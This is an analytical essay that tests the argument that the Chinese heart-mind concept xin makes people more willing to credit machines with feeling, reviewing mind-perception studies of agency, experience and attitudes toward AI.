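# Does a unified concept of heart and mind lead people to credit machines with feeling?

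## The argument and the ideas it uses

Western respondents tend to say that machines can think but cannot feel. One explanation is that Westerners habitually treat thought and emotion as separate things. The Chinese word xin (心), often translated as "heart-mind", refers to the heart as the organ of both. If the explanation is right, people who think with that concept should be more willing to accept that a machine feels once they accept that it thinks.

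Suppose two people watch a machine solve a hard geometry problem. It starts on one construction, abandons it, returns to an earlier step and finishes the proof. One viewer says that the machine was thinking but felt nothing. The other believes that thinking about a problem already means being drawn toward some answers and put off by others, so either the machine had something like feeling or "thinking" is the wrong word for what it did. The two may agree about how the machine works, but they disagree about what a mind is.

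### What people judge when they judge a mind

When people judge which mental capacities another being has, psychologists call it "mind perception". People do this constantly, according to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), because they need to predict what others feel and will do next. Different studies have found one, two or three dimensions in these judgments. The argument about xin relies on the two-dimensional model, which goes back to a 2007 survey by Gray, Gray and Wegner.

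One dimension is agency, the perceived capacity to think, plan, remember and control oneself. The other is experience, the perceived capacity to feel things such as pain, hunger, fear and joy. The agency–experience gap is a being's rated agency minus its rated experience. If someone rates a machine 5 out of 7 for agency and 2 for experience, the gap is 3.

Xin spans both sides of that division. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind (Heart-Mind) in Chinese Philosophy*, the character began as a picture of a heart, and Chinese thinkers of the sixth to third centuries BCE credited the organ with thinking, understanding and knowing, as well as intention, emotion and desire. English speakers usually divide these between the head and the heart.

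Mind perception depends on the person judging, so it can change while the machine stays the same. For example, people who imagine others treating a robot kindly attribute more mind to it, according to the review of earlier work in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. People may credit feeling to a machine that has none, or deny it to one that has some. The argument about xin concerns how people reach such judgments and leaves open which are true.

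These judgments have consequences even when they are mistaken. *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* (Lima, Zhunis and colleagues, 2021) summarises research that links perceived experience to the granting of moral rights and perceived agency to responsibility. In the 2007 survey, respondents' views on which of two characters more deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with perceived agency but only 0.22 with perceived experience. Their reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with perceived experience. So people who rate a machine high on agency and near zero on experience see it as something they can blame but cannot hurt. If people who use the concept of xin credit the same machine with more feeling, they will probably also worry more about how others treat it.

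Experimental support for the part of the argument about responsibility is weaker than those correlations suggest. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, an experiment with about a hundred participants, the researchers led one group to perceive more mind in an AI system. That group assigned somewhat more moral responsibility to the AI and somewhat less to the company behind it, though both differences only just passed a one-tailed significance test. The manipulation raised ratings of both agency and experience, so the result cannot show which of the two changed how participants assigned responsibility.

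### The five premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Gap premise: Western respondents rate machines higher on agency than on experience.
2. Cause premise: They do so because their concept of mind separates cognition from emotion.
3. Unity premise: The concept of xin joins cognition and emotion in one faculty.
4. Transmission premise: People in cultures shaped by that concept still use it when they judge minds today.
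5. Inference premise: Someone who uses it and grants that a machine thinks will tend to grant that it feels.

The conclusion is that people who use the concept of xin should credit capable machines with more feeling than Western respondents do, and should show a smaller gap between the agency and the experience they attribute to those machines.

The argument covers only "capable" machines because the inference premise applies only once a person has accepted that the machine thinks. It therefore doesn't apply to simple machines such as toasters, and a fair test needs a machine that both groups regard as thinking.

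Without the gap premise, there is no Western gap to explain or to compare with anyone else's. The cause premise is easier to overlook because the gap can seem to need no explanation, but it could have causes other than people's concept of mind. According to *Uncanny Valley in Conversation*, people build machines to compute and plan, so agency rarely clashes with their idea of a machine, whereas they regard the ability to feel as a defining feature of being human. If that fully explained the gap, a Chinese respondent with the same expectations of machines would show the same gap, whatever her concept of mind.

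The cause premise concerns the separation of thinking from feeling, which writers on East and West often confuse with the separation of mind from body. Someone who believes in an immaterial soul can still hold that it both reasons and grieves. Evidence that Western cultures are dualist about mind and body therefore does not establish the cause premise.

The unity premise has to mean that thinking and feeling are inseparable, not just that one organ does both. A tongue tastes food and shapes speech, but a person who loses the sense of taste can still talk. If xin were like that, a machine could think without feeling, and the Chinese concept would allow the combination that the argument expects people who use the concept to find odd. In *Between Psychology and Philosophy* (2020), the American philosopher Michael Slote writes, "For the West, minds can contain emotions but needn't," whereas he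 takes the idea of a heart-mind to suggest that mind and emotion are inseparable.

The argument depends on transmission, the passing of ideas from old books to living people, because its premise is about philosophers who died more than two thousand years ago and its conclusion is about people who fill in questionnaires today. The survival of the word is not enough to show transmission, since English speakers learn poems by heart without supposing that the heart stores them. Even Krikke, who is sympathetic to cultural explanations, concedes in *Between Instinct and Consciousness*, an essay on East Asian thought and technology, that attitudes to technology in Chinese cities today owe more to state-driven materialism and rapid industrialization than to Daoist cosmology.

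The remaining premise, the inference premise, is the most open to objection. A person might believe that thinking and feeling always come together in human beings but treat machines as an exception. Or she might accept the link for machines too, and conclude that because a machine feels nothing, it does not really think. The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa leans towards this second view in *Robot Cognition Requires Thinking and Feeling*. He holds that emotion and cognition cannot be separated, and so doubts that true intelligence can exist without emotion. His claim is about machines themselves, but a survey respondent could reason the same way.

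The two routes look the same if one measures only the gap between the agency and experience ratings. The respondent who gave the machine 5 for agency and 2 for experience could narrow the gap from 3 to 1 by raising experience to 4 or by lowering agency to 3. Only the first change fits the conclusion, so a smaller gap among users of the concept of xin would confirm the argument only if their ratings of feeling were also higher.

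Because the argument needs all five premises, moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, should give all five together about a one in three chance. The conclusion could still be true even if the argument's explanation for it is wrong. For example, Chinese respondents might rate machines higher on feeling because they use them more, or because they hold some form of animism, the belief that objects or natural things have spirit or life.

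### Where the argument comes from

No single work appears to state the whole argument. The five premises are a reconstruction from claims that philosophers, psychologists and essayists have made separately, mostly for other purposes.

Among philosophers, Slote comes closest. Slote (2018), in *Yin-Yang and the Heart-Mind*, argues that "heart-mind" describes human psychology more accurately than "mind" because no psychology can function without emotion. His later book gives the reasoning. Western analytic philosophers, he says, treat belief and desire as the building blocks of a working mind. Desire brings emotion with it, since a person who wants to join a club will be disposed to feel disappointed if the club turns her down. Belief is harder to link to emotion, because most Western philosophers regard it as purely intellectual. Slote replies that to believe a claim is to favour it over its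 rivals, and he takes "favour" literally, as an emotion of the kind a man has when he favours one nephew over another. He also points to action. A hungry person who believes there is no food in the house goes out to look for some, and Slote thinks a wholly inert belief would not engage with the hunger in this way.

A chess program is a possible counterexample to these arguments. It ranks one move above another and acts on the ranking, and many people would say that it does so without any emotion. Slote would have to show either that the program does not favour its move in his sense or that it has some trace of feeling. The argument about attributions, however, requires only that many people hold a concept of mind like the one he defends, whether or not he is right.

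Slote's evidence on that point is mixed. He says in a footnote that he has never heard of a Chinese philosopher explicitly defending the intrinsic link between the cognitive and the emotional, and he wonders whether it seemed too natural to need defending. He also repeats a story from the Japanese philosopher Seisuke Hayakawa. When Japanese philosophers began translating analytic philosophy, they had to invent a new word for "belief" because the existing one had too many connotations beyond the intellectual. The story supports Slote's contrast between the traditions, but it also means that Japanese philosophers now have a word for belief without emotion, so a concept of mind can change under foreign influence.

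Others have written about the Western half of the argument without mentioning xin. In *Uncanny Valets*, the historian of science Amanda Rees finds both the gap and a version of its cause in popular fiction. She writes that robots in Western stories are threatening because they have "brains but no heart or conscience", and she relates Western unease about machines to dualistic thinking, which she finds weaker in cultures shaped by Shinto, Daoism and Buddhism. The dualisms she names, between mind and body and between human and animal, are not quite what the cause premise requires. She also warns that attitudes across cultures are more ambivalent than simple contrasts between East and West suggest.

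The idea that the way people group mental capacities might affect how they respond to AI comes from cross-cultural psychology. In 2021 the psychologist Kara Weisman and colleagues published interviews with adults and children in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. According to Inverse's *Sunday Scaries*, people in all five countries overwhelmingly distinguished cognitive abilities from bodily sensations, but they differed in where they placed social and emotional abilities. The researchers suggested that such differences may influence, among other things, whether people fear or embrace AI. This suggestion concerns attitudes to AI in general rather than how people rate its feelings.

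The piece that most directly connects xin and AI is a 2018 essay in Asia Times. It describes xin as the closest Chinese equivalent of "consciousness", adds that xin has an ethical side and that a person must cultivate it, and raises the question of what kind of consciousness Chinese AI would reveal. It argues that Chinese engineers will build their own culture's assumptions into their systems, as American and Indian engineers will build in theirs. The essay says little about how Chinese people judge the minds of machines. The closest it comes is a remark that children who talk to Tmall Genie, Alibaba's home assistant, grow up feeling that they can communicate with machines as they do with people. That is an effect of familiarity, and American children with a talking speaker at home might show it too. The essay could also support the opposite prediction, since it states that the heart sets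 humans apart from other living things and expresses doubt that digital machines can duplicate a brain.

Writers who had the other parts of the argument available have tended to argue differently. Krikke says that xin is not a separate rational faculty, which is close to the unity premise, but he explains East Asian warmth toward robots by animism. In *The Eastern Construction of the Artificial Mind*, Vallverdú (2011) compared Eastern and Western thinking about AI and robots and concluded that there is no real Eastern model of the artificial mind. His main example of a distinctively Eastern attitude is the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori, who held that robots, like all things, have the Buddha-nature within them. On that view, a robot's standing does not depend on its being able to think.

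Some Chinese philosophers who use the concept of xin deny that machines have it. Zhang (2022), in *儒释心智体用论视角中的机器人有“心”论*, draws on Confucian and Buddhist theories of mind to rebut the claim that robots have xin. Zhang argues that mental activity needs an inner subject, and that performing the functions of a mind is not the same as having a whole one. Zhang and Yu (2024), in *机器无心人有心* ("machines have no xin, people have xin"), likewise argue that the gap between mind and machine is unbridgeable. These philosophers know the concept well, and it has not led them to credit machines with feeling. But they are professionals defending a thesis, and ordinary respondents may judge quite differently.

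## The gap between thinking and feeling in judgments of machines

Much of the research behind the idea that people judge thinking and feeling in machines differently builds on the 2007 survey, in which only one of the thirteen characters was a machine. The survey tested whether people treat mind as a single quantity, which a being has more or less of, or as several.

### The 2007 survey

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, analysed 2,399 questionnaires that 2,040 people completed on a website. The questionnaires covered 13 characters. Seven were living humans: a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. Respondents read that Kismet was a "sociable" robot that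 picks up social signals from sight and sound and responds with gaze, facial expression, posture and babbling.

In each questionnaire, respondents compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on one of 18 mental capacities. Someone who chose the questionnaire on pain, for example, rated on a five-point scale whether the girl or the chimpanzee was more capable of feeling pain. Respondents did not have to consider another capacity, such as planning, unless they took another questionnaire.

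The researchers averaged the answers into a score for each character on each capacity, then found two groups of capacities on which the characters' scores rose and fell together. Eleven capacities made up the dimension they named experience: hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Seven others made up agency: self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. They reported that experience explained 88 percent of the variance in the scores and agency 8 percent.

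People rated the robot Kismet as having moderate agency and very little experience. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, place its agency between that of a chimpanzee and a five-year-old child, and its experience at about the level of a dead woman's. People also rated God as having much agency and little experience, so this gap is not unique to machines.

The respondents were Western in the loose sense that most such studies use. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception*, report that 78 percent were White, 70 percent were Christian and about three-quarters gave an American political affiliation. Republicans credited the robot Kismet with less agency than Democrats did, but the researchers ran 234 such comparisons, and about a dozen would reach significance by chance.

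A bigger problem with using the survey to support the gap premise is that respondents only compared characters with each other. Nobody rated Kismet's ability to plan and its ability to feel pain on the same scale, so its moderate agency and low experience are positions in two separate rankings. A respondent could think Kismet plans badly and still rank it above a frog at planning. To measure the gap, researchers need people to rate the same machine on both kinds of capacity, as they did in later work.

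### What factor analysis does

Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding which answers rise and fall together. These patterns suggest how people group mental capacities. Gray and colleagues used principal components analysis, a closely related method. In the invented ratings below, one person scores four beings from 1 to 7.

| | Planning | Remembering | Hunger | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
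| Rock | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Frog | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Robot | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Adult | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Planning and remembering rise and fall together across the rows of the table, with a correlation of 0.99, and so do hunger and fear. The correlation between planning and hunger is only 0.41. Two numbers for each being, one for planning and remembering and one for hunger and fear, would therefore preserve almost everything in the table, and a factor analysis would yield two dimensions. The researcher has to choose a label for each dimension by looking at which capacities belong to it.

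The result also depends on which beings are in the table, even when the person's idea of mind stays the same. Without the robot, the correlation between planning and hunger rises to 0.74. Without the frog as well, only the rock and the adult remain, so every capacity correlates perfectly with every other and one dimension is enough.

A capacity's "loading" on a dimension is its correlation with that dimension. In the 2007 data, hunger falls clearly under experience (0.97, versus 0.15 on agency) and self-control clearly under agency (0.97, versus 0.18 on experience). Thought loads heavily on both, with 0.73 on agency and 0.68 on experience, so it falls under agency by only a small margin.

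The loadings also give a rough correlation between any two capacities, found by multiplying their loadings on each dimension and adding the products. The result is 0.95 for thought and pleasure and 0.89 for thought and memory. So the characters that respondents considered better thinkers were very largely the ones they considered more capable of pleasure. This is a problem for citing the survey as proof that Westerners keep thinking and feeling apart.

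The 88 and 8 percent figures can also mislead because, judging by the loadings, they describe the data before "rotation". In this step, researchers turn the dimensions, like axes on a graph, so that each capacity lies as close as possible to one of them. After rotation, experience and agency each explain about 48 percent of the differences between characters. Before it, a single dimension running from no mind to full mind explained 88 percent, and the second dimension was a small correction.

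### Three meanings of "split"

The claim that Westerners split thinking from feeling could mean that their ratings of many beings fall along two dimensions, or that their ratings of a single being show an agency–experience gap. It could also mean that Westerners do not infer that a being feels when they learn that it thinks. Their coupling would then be weak. Coupling is the degree to which a person's ratings of a being's thinking and feeling pull each other closer.

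These three claims are easy to confuse, but any one of them can be true while the other two are false. Suppose three people rate four beings, one of them a chatbot, on agency and experience, in that order. They then hear that engineers have made the chatbot much better at planning and reasoning, and they rate it again.

| | Frog | God | Adult | Chatbot | Improved chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
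| Ada | 2 / 6 | 7 / 2 | 7 / 7 | 3 / 3 | 6 / 6 |
| Ben | 3 / 1 | 7 / 5 | 6 / 4 | 4 / 2 | 7 / 5 |
| Cleo | 2 / 2 | 5 / 5 | 7 / 7 | 3 / 3 | 6 / 3 |

Ada's ratings need two dimensions, because she rates a frog high on feeling and low on thinking, and God the reverse. She sees no gap between the two in the chatbot, and when its thinking improves, she raises her rating of its feeling as well. Ben sees a two-point gap in everything he rates, but his thinking and feeling ratings are perfectly correlated, so one dimension describes them. He also raises both ratings when the chatbot improves. Cleo's ratings at first fit one dimension and show no gap. Only she leaves her rating of the chatbot's feeling unchanged when she hears that it thinks better.

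The argument about xin works only if Western respondents are like Cleo and move from "it thinks" to "it feels" less readily than people who use the concept. If they were like Ben, they would already be making that move, and a joined concept of heart and mind would have little left to change. The 2007 survey and most of those that followed measured the dimensions of perceived minds or the gap between ratings of thinking and feeling, which doesn't directly show how readily people infer one from the other. Testing that directly takes an experiment that changes what people believe about a machine's thinking and then checks whether their ratings of its feeling change too.

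### Rival counts of the dimensions

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people’s conceptions of mental life*, disputed even the claim about two dimensions. They objected that the 2007 survey showed how people compare beings rather than how they divide up mental life. If one group of respondents ranks the characters on joy and another ranks them on pain, the two rankings may match without anyone thinking that joy and pain belong together.

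Weisman and colleagues therefore reversed the design and had each participant judge a single being on 40 capacities, from 0 for "not at all capable" to 6 for "highly capable". In the first study, about 200 Americans judged a beetle and about 200 judged a robot. The researchers chose these two because they expected people to disagree about them, and disagreement can show which capacities go together in people's minds. If those who grant the robot joy also tend to grant it pride, joy and pride probably do. A second study repeated the first, a third had 400 people rate the beetle and the robot side by side, and a fourth divided 431 people among 21 beings, from a stapler to an adult human.

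All four studies produced three dimensions, which the researchers called body, heart and mind. Each of them mixes agency with experience:

- Body covers hunger, pain, tiredness and fear, but also free will and having intentions.
- Heart covers pride, guilt, embarrassment and love, along with telling right from wrong and self-restraint.
- Mind covers remembering, making choices and working toward a goal, together with seeing, hearing and sensing temperature.

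Weisman and colleagues reproduced the older result when they used the older method. They had 248 people compare pairs of characters on the original 18 capacities and found dimensions close to agency and experience. The same happened when 549 people compared pairs on the longer list of 40. So the number of dimensions changed with the task but hardly at all with the list of capacities.

The size of the gap therefore depends on which capacities a researcher asks about. Participants readily granted robots some capacities that look like experience, such as seeing and sensing temperatures, but denied them several that look like agency, including free will and telling right from wrong. A researcher who measured experience by sight and agency by free will might well find that people credit robots with more experience than agency. The gap premise is safer if it refers to narrower capacities, such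 as memory and planning on one side and pain and joy on the other.

The loadings of two items bear even more directly on the argument about xin. In the first study, "having thoughts" loaded 0.51 on body and 0.55 on heart, but only 0.21 on mind. For these Americans, having thoughts went with pain and pride more than with remembering and seeing. "Holding beliefs" loaded 0.77 on heart and 0.12 on mind. Ordinary Americans do not seem to share the purely intellectual view of belief that Slote attributes to Western philosophers. Weisman and colleagues suspect a difference in vocabulary, since "beliefs" can mean moral or personal convictions in everyday speech. They may well be right, but this does not explain the result for thoughts.

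A Western respondent may say that a robot remembers and works toward goals without meaning that it thinks in the full sense. She may believe that real thought comes with feelings, and that the robot has neither. Her ratings would still show a gap between agency and experience, because questionnaires usually measure agency by planning, memory and self-control.

Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, also found three dimensions, but divided them differently. He objected that the 2007 agency dimension mixed different kinds of capacities, and that capacities such as consciousness and pride loaded almost equally on both of the 2007 dimensions. In his first study, 148 students each rated one of 16 agents on 28 capacities. One dimension, affect, combined bodily states such as hunger and pain with emotions such as anger and joy. What Gray and colleagues had called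 agency split into two dimensions. Malle called these moral and mental regulation, which includes holding values, deliberating and choosing, and reality interaction, which includes perceiving, knowing, remembering and communicating.

This means an average "agency" score could be misleading for a machine. A robot that sees, remembers and talks, but has no values and does not deliberate, could get a middling score that describes neither half of agency well. Of the two halves, moral and mental regulation sounds more like what people mean by thinking.

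Malle's three dimensions held up in a second study with 54 capacities and 415 people. They mostly held up when he asked two groups of about a hundred people which capacities they would like a robot to have, rather than which it has. But when a later group of 159 answered that question, five dimensions gave the clearest result. Affect divided into negative and positive feelings, and moral capacities separated from social understanding. Another 304 people used the same list to judge what humans or robots can do, and their answers still produced three dimensions. The difference probably doesn't mean that people use one concept of mind to describe robots and another to say what they want from them. The number of dimensions seems to depend partly on the question, though not consistently.

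In his first study, Malle also reported an analysis that allowed the dimensions to correlate. Affect correlated at 0.21 with moral and mental regulation and at 0.18 with reality interaction, so an agent's rated ability to think and perceive only weakly predicted its rated ability to feel. These correlations partly reflect Malle's choice of agents, because they pool ratings of very different ones, including rabbits, robots and a city council.

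At the other extreme, Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022) argue in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* that one dimension is enough. They ran four studies with psychology students in Sydney, in groups of 37 to 156. Every student rated at least 40 entities, including chairs, bacteria, whales, a court of law, Google and Siri, on six to nine capacities. A single dimension explained 80 to 85 percent of the variance. Nearly all of the nine statistical methods used to count dimensions gave a count of one, and the results were similar whether students rated one entity at a time or one capacity at a time.

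This conflicts with the 2007 survey less than it appears to. Before rotation, one dimension explained 88 percent of the variance there too, and the disagreement is largely over whether the small remainder should count as a separate dimension. The result also depends on which beings are rated. Rocks and chairs have no capacities and adult humans have all of them, so if many beings on the list are near those extremes, the ratings will vary mostly along one dimension, as the invented ratings did without the frog and the robot. Tzelios and colleagues concede that so few capacities may not cover all of mental life. They also averaged over students before counting dimensions, which removes the individual differences that a study of coupling should keep.

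A single dimension of mind is compatible with the gap premise, as Ben's ratings show. It is a bigger problem for the cause premise, that a divided concept of mind produces the gap. If people in a Western country can sort 40 beings quite well by how much mind they have overall, finding two dimensions in another survey is poor evidence for a divided concept.

The schemes count different numbers of dimensions, but they share a distinction between bodily sensation and cognition. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, a study of how American adults think about the minds of infants and children, finds a sharp line between the two and identifies counterparts to it in the schemes of Gray, Weisman and Malle. The five-country study by Weisman and colleagues also found it. But hunger and pain are the easy cases. A person can deny that a machine feels hunger because it has no stomach, whatever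 she believes about emotion and thought. The cause premise is about emotion, which the schemes classify differently. Malle's groups it with bodily feeling, while Weisman's puts much of it in a separate dimension with morality.

### Ratings of current AI

The gap between thinking and feeling has held up better than the theory of two dimensions. Ladak and colleagues asked 975 Americans to judge 26 entities, 14 of them AI systems. Each participant saw short descriptions and pictures of half the entities and rated, on scales from 0 to 100, how able each one was to make plans and control itself, and how able it was to feel pain and pleasure.

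Every AI scored higher on agency than on experience. Average agency ranged from 22 for Jennie, a robot puppy, to 39 for Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. Average experience ranged from 5 for the Roomba vacuum cleaner to 17 for Jennie. ChatGPT's experience rating did not differ significantly from a rock's, and all the AIs scored far below an ant. An adult human scored 94 for agency and 97 for experience. Only a corporation had a profile like the AIs', with participants also considering it better at planning than at feeling.

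Jennie is the exception. It had the lowest agency rating of the 14 AIs and the highest experience rating, with only five points between them. Ladak and colleagues suggest that its lifelike appearance and its purpose as a companion raised the experience rating. If so, people can credit a machine with some feeling because it looks like a puppy, without first deciding that it thinks well. In the argument about xin, by contrast, people credit a machine with feeling because they think it can think. Researchers who used robots with faces or fur could easily mistake one effect for the other.

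Even the highest agency rating was below the middle of the scale, so many of these participants apparently did not accept that the machines think, which the inference premise requires them to accept. Their low ratings for experience are therefore little evidence of what they would infer if they believed the machines could think.

Other questions produce much higher ratings for thinking. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, reports that 529 people rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots, but not above adults, on a dimension he calls Thinking. On experience, they rated it below everything except robots. In the survey by Ladak and colleagues, ChatGPT's agency was rated below that of a cat and an ant. The most likely reason for the difference is the wording of the questions. An ant colony visibly shows self-control and works toward goals, whereas a chatbot is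 best at answering questions. Stone also gave some participants a news story that described the chatbot in human terms and others one that used computational terms, but their ratings did not differ.

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, found the widest gap. In the summer of 2024 they asked 410 American adults how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, on a scale from 1 to 100. The ten states that stood for intelligence, such as reasoning, planning and knowing, averaged 59. The ten that stood for experience, such as guilt, hope, admiration and resentment, averaged 12. None of those ten was hunger or bodily pain, so the gap does not arise only because chatbots have no bodies. Americans credited a machine with a fair amount of thinking and hardly any emotion, which is close to what the argument requires.

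It is less clear whether the gap is closing as people get used to chatbots. In the 2024 sample, 43 percent denied that ChatGPT had any consciousness, up from a third in Colombatto and Fleming's survey of 300 Americans about a year earlier. Yet according to the University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, people in the earlier survey who used ChatGPT more were more likely to grant it some consciousness, which might suggest that attributions of feeling would rise as use spread. The 2024 participants also did a quiz with advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT. This probably does not explain the rise in denials, since those who took the quiz before rating ChatGPT's consciousness gave slightly higher ratings than those who took it afterwards.

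The gap also appears in more recent ratings. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, recruited passers-by at community fairs, shops, campus centres and a museum. On scales from 1 to 7, participants gave AI in general an average of 4.2 for agency and 2.3 for experience. The highest experience rating from any participant was 4.7. They then read a description of an AI companion called Jackie, which presented it as either having a mind or having none, and chatted with it for 15 minutes. Afterwards they gave Jackie an average of 3.9 for agency and 2.3 for experience. Jackie ran on Replika, an app that people use for friendship and romance, so this was a reasonable test of whether conversation alone could close the gap.

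These surveys measure the gap between the two kinds of ratings, but one also gives a rough idea of how closely they are related. The averages and spreads that Colombatto and colleagues report imply that ratings of ChatGPT's intelligence and experience correlated at about 0.42 across participants. A participant who rated its intelligence ten points higher than another did would tend to rate its experience about three points higher. Ladak and colleagues describe an earlier study that hints at a similar link, in which ratings of both agency and experience rose after people read ChatGPT's answers to three short prompts.

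Neither result proves that Americans infer feeling from thought. Some people choose high numbers whatever the question, which alone would produce a positive correlation. ChatGPT's answers may also have sounded both warm and clever. But many experience ratings were near the bottom of the scale, where they had little room to vary, which could hide a stronger connection. Taken at face value, a correlation of 0.42 puts American respondents somewhere between Ben and Cleo. They give machines far less credit for feeling than for thinking, but the two ratings are not independent. The argument about xin holds only if the ratings are more closely tied among people who use that concept.

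## Whether separating thought from emotion explains Western judgments

According to the cause premise, Americans rate machines higher on thinking than on feeling because their concept of mind separates the two. Good evidence for this would show that people who separate thinking and feeling less sharply see a smaller gap between them in the same being. The closest evidence comes from a comparison of how people in North America and Fiji see God.

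### God's feelings in Fiji and North America

Willard and McNamara (2019), in *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, compared 202 psychology students in Vancouver, 186 American adults recruited online, 214 Fijians of Indian descent, and 77 indigenous Fijians from the Yasawa Islands. The indigenous Fijians were all Christian, and the Indo-Fijians were Hindu or Muslim. Participants rated "most people" and God from −2 to 2 on 18 capacities adapted from the 2007 survey. They rated God in comparison with most people, for example on how good God is at remembering things, because Fijians tend to give God the highest possible rating when the question is abstract.

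North Americans rated God high on agency and very low on experience, as respondents had in 2007. Fijians also rated God high on agency, but they rated God's experience much closer to humans', and the indigenous Christians rated it higher. This supports the idea that separating thought from emotion explains Western judgments, because it rules out some simpler explanations. Familiarity with computers cannot explain why North Americans credit God with so little feeling, because God is not a machine. Christianity alone cannot explain it either, because the indigenous Fijians were also Christians.

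Willard and McNamara suggest in their conclusion that a long philosophical tradition focused on reason may have made cultures of European origin more likely to look down on emotion and elevate intellect. A God who thinks but does not feel, they write, may reflect that ideal. This explanation for the differences they found in ratings is a conjecture, since they did not measure how highly participants valued reason. They describe the research as exploratory.

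The conjecture is also about valuing reason over emotion, whereas the cause premise is about separating the two. A person can rank reason above emotion and still believe that nobody has one without the other. Even if an ideal of pure intellect explains why North Americans think God feels little, it is hard to extend to a robot vacuum cleaner. Americans also rate the vacuum cleaner higher on agency than on experience, but they presumably do not regard it as perfect.

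The factor analyses are weaker evidence than the average ratings that separating thought from emotion explains Western judgments. North Americans' answers produced two dimensions, close to agency and experience, for both humans and God. Fijians' answers produced three. In their ratings of humans, agency split into one dimension with planning and thinking and another with knowing right from wrong and understanding others' feelings. In their ratings of God, experience split into one dimension with hope, anger and embarrassment and another with hunger, fear and the desire for possessions.

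The Fijians divided minds more finely than the North Americans, and none of their dimensions joined thinking to emotions such as fear and anger. In ratings of humans, thinking loaded at −0.27 on the Fijian experience dimension and −0.04 on the North American one. As far as these data show, Fijians credit God with feeling without a concept that unites feeling with thought. If so, something other than the structure of their concept closes the gap.

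In North American ratings of God, joy loaded 0.81 on agency and only 0.15 on experience, so people who credited God with more thought also tended to credit God with more joy. This may only mean that believers rate God highly on everything good, but it is still unexpected if North Americans separate thought from emotion.

But these structures are rough. Answers in Fiji were less closely related to each other, possibly because participants were less used to questionnaires. The indigenous group was also too small to analyse alone. The North American group may not hold purely Western ideas about the mind either. About 44 percent of Vancouver's population is Asian-Canadian, so some of the students may have grown up with Chinese ideas about the mind.

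### Why a divided concept does not predict the gap

The cause premise has a logical problem that even perfect data would not solve. Someone who regards thinking and feeling as separate can accept a being that thinks without feeling, but she can just as easily accept one that feels without thinking. Most people would say that a newborn baby feels a great deal and plans nothing. Separating thought from feeling therefore makes both judgments possible, but it doesn't explain why people judge the baby one way and the machine the other. That difference has to come from what they believe about babies and machines.

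A defender of the cause premise could reply that Western thought also tends to model reasoning on calculation, which would place machines on the thinking side of the divide from the start. That may be true, but a person could believe that reasoning is like calculation whether or not she separates thinking from emotion in human beings. There are also simpler explanations for why people expect machines to calculate, such as the fact that machines already do so.

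### How far Americans separate the two

If Americans kept thinking and feeling entirely separate, learning that a machine could do one would not change their judgment of whether it could do the other. Four experiments in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* come close to testing this prediction. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. All 2,702 participants were American adults from the online research platform Prolific.

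Participants read about Corion, a fictional AI assistant that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. In the first experiment, with 254 people, half read that Corion acts independently and can turn itself on, and half read that it cannot. In the second, with 256 people, half read that Corion has sensations, moods and emotions, and half read that it has none. Everyone then rated Corion's autonomy (the capacity to govern itself) and sentience (the capacity to sense and feel) from 0 to 100. The table shows how much each description raised the average ratings compared with its opposite.

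| Description of Corion | Rise in rated autonomy | Rise in rated sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 63 points | 30 points |
| Sentient | 37 points | 63 points |

The two descriptions had equally large effects on the capacities they described, so their effects on the other capacity are easy to compare. The description of sentience raised perceived autonomy by 37 points, or 1.64 standard deviations, and the description of autonomy raised perceived sentience by 30 points, or 1.30 standard deviations. Americans therefore infer autonomy from sentience more readily than the reverse, but they do both. Even in the weaker direction, the rating of sentience rose by almost five points for every ten-point rise in autonomy. The researchers assigned people to the descriptions at random, so a general preference for high numbers, which could have produced the correlation in ratings of ChatGPT, cannot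 explain these effects.

This is a problem for the cause premise, but autonomy is not quite the same as thinking. Corion solved problems in every version of the story, so the experiments do not show what people infer from problem-solving alone. The autonomous Corion also stopped its calculations to read about wind and heat, which sounds like curiosity. Participants may have inferred feeling from this apparent desire rather than from intellectual ability.

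The stronger inference, from feeling to autonomy, may depend on what Americans take "sentience" to mean. In one pilot study, participants explained the word in terms of thinking as well as feeling and awareness. In another, they associated it with capacities that included free will and human-like intelligence. To such people, "Corion is sentient" partly means that Corion thinks. This could explain why the effects differ in size, and it is further evidence that Americans do not neatly divide the mind into thought and feeling.

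Participants link autonomy and sentience by default, but they can imagine one without the other when a description covers both. In the third and fourth experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, everyone learned whether Corion was autonomous and whether it was sentient. The effects of one capacity on ratings of the other became much smaller. Sentience accounted for 4 to 5 percent of the variance in perceived autonomy that the other factors left unexplained, and autonomy for about 2 percent of the corresponding variance in perceived sentience. Participants who read that Corion governed itself but felt nothing seem largely to have accepted the combination.

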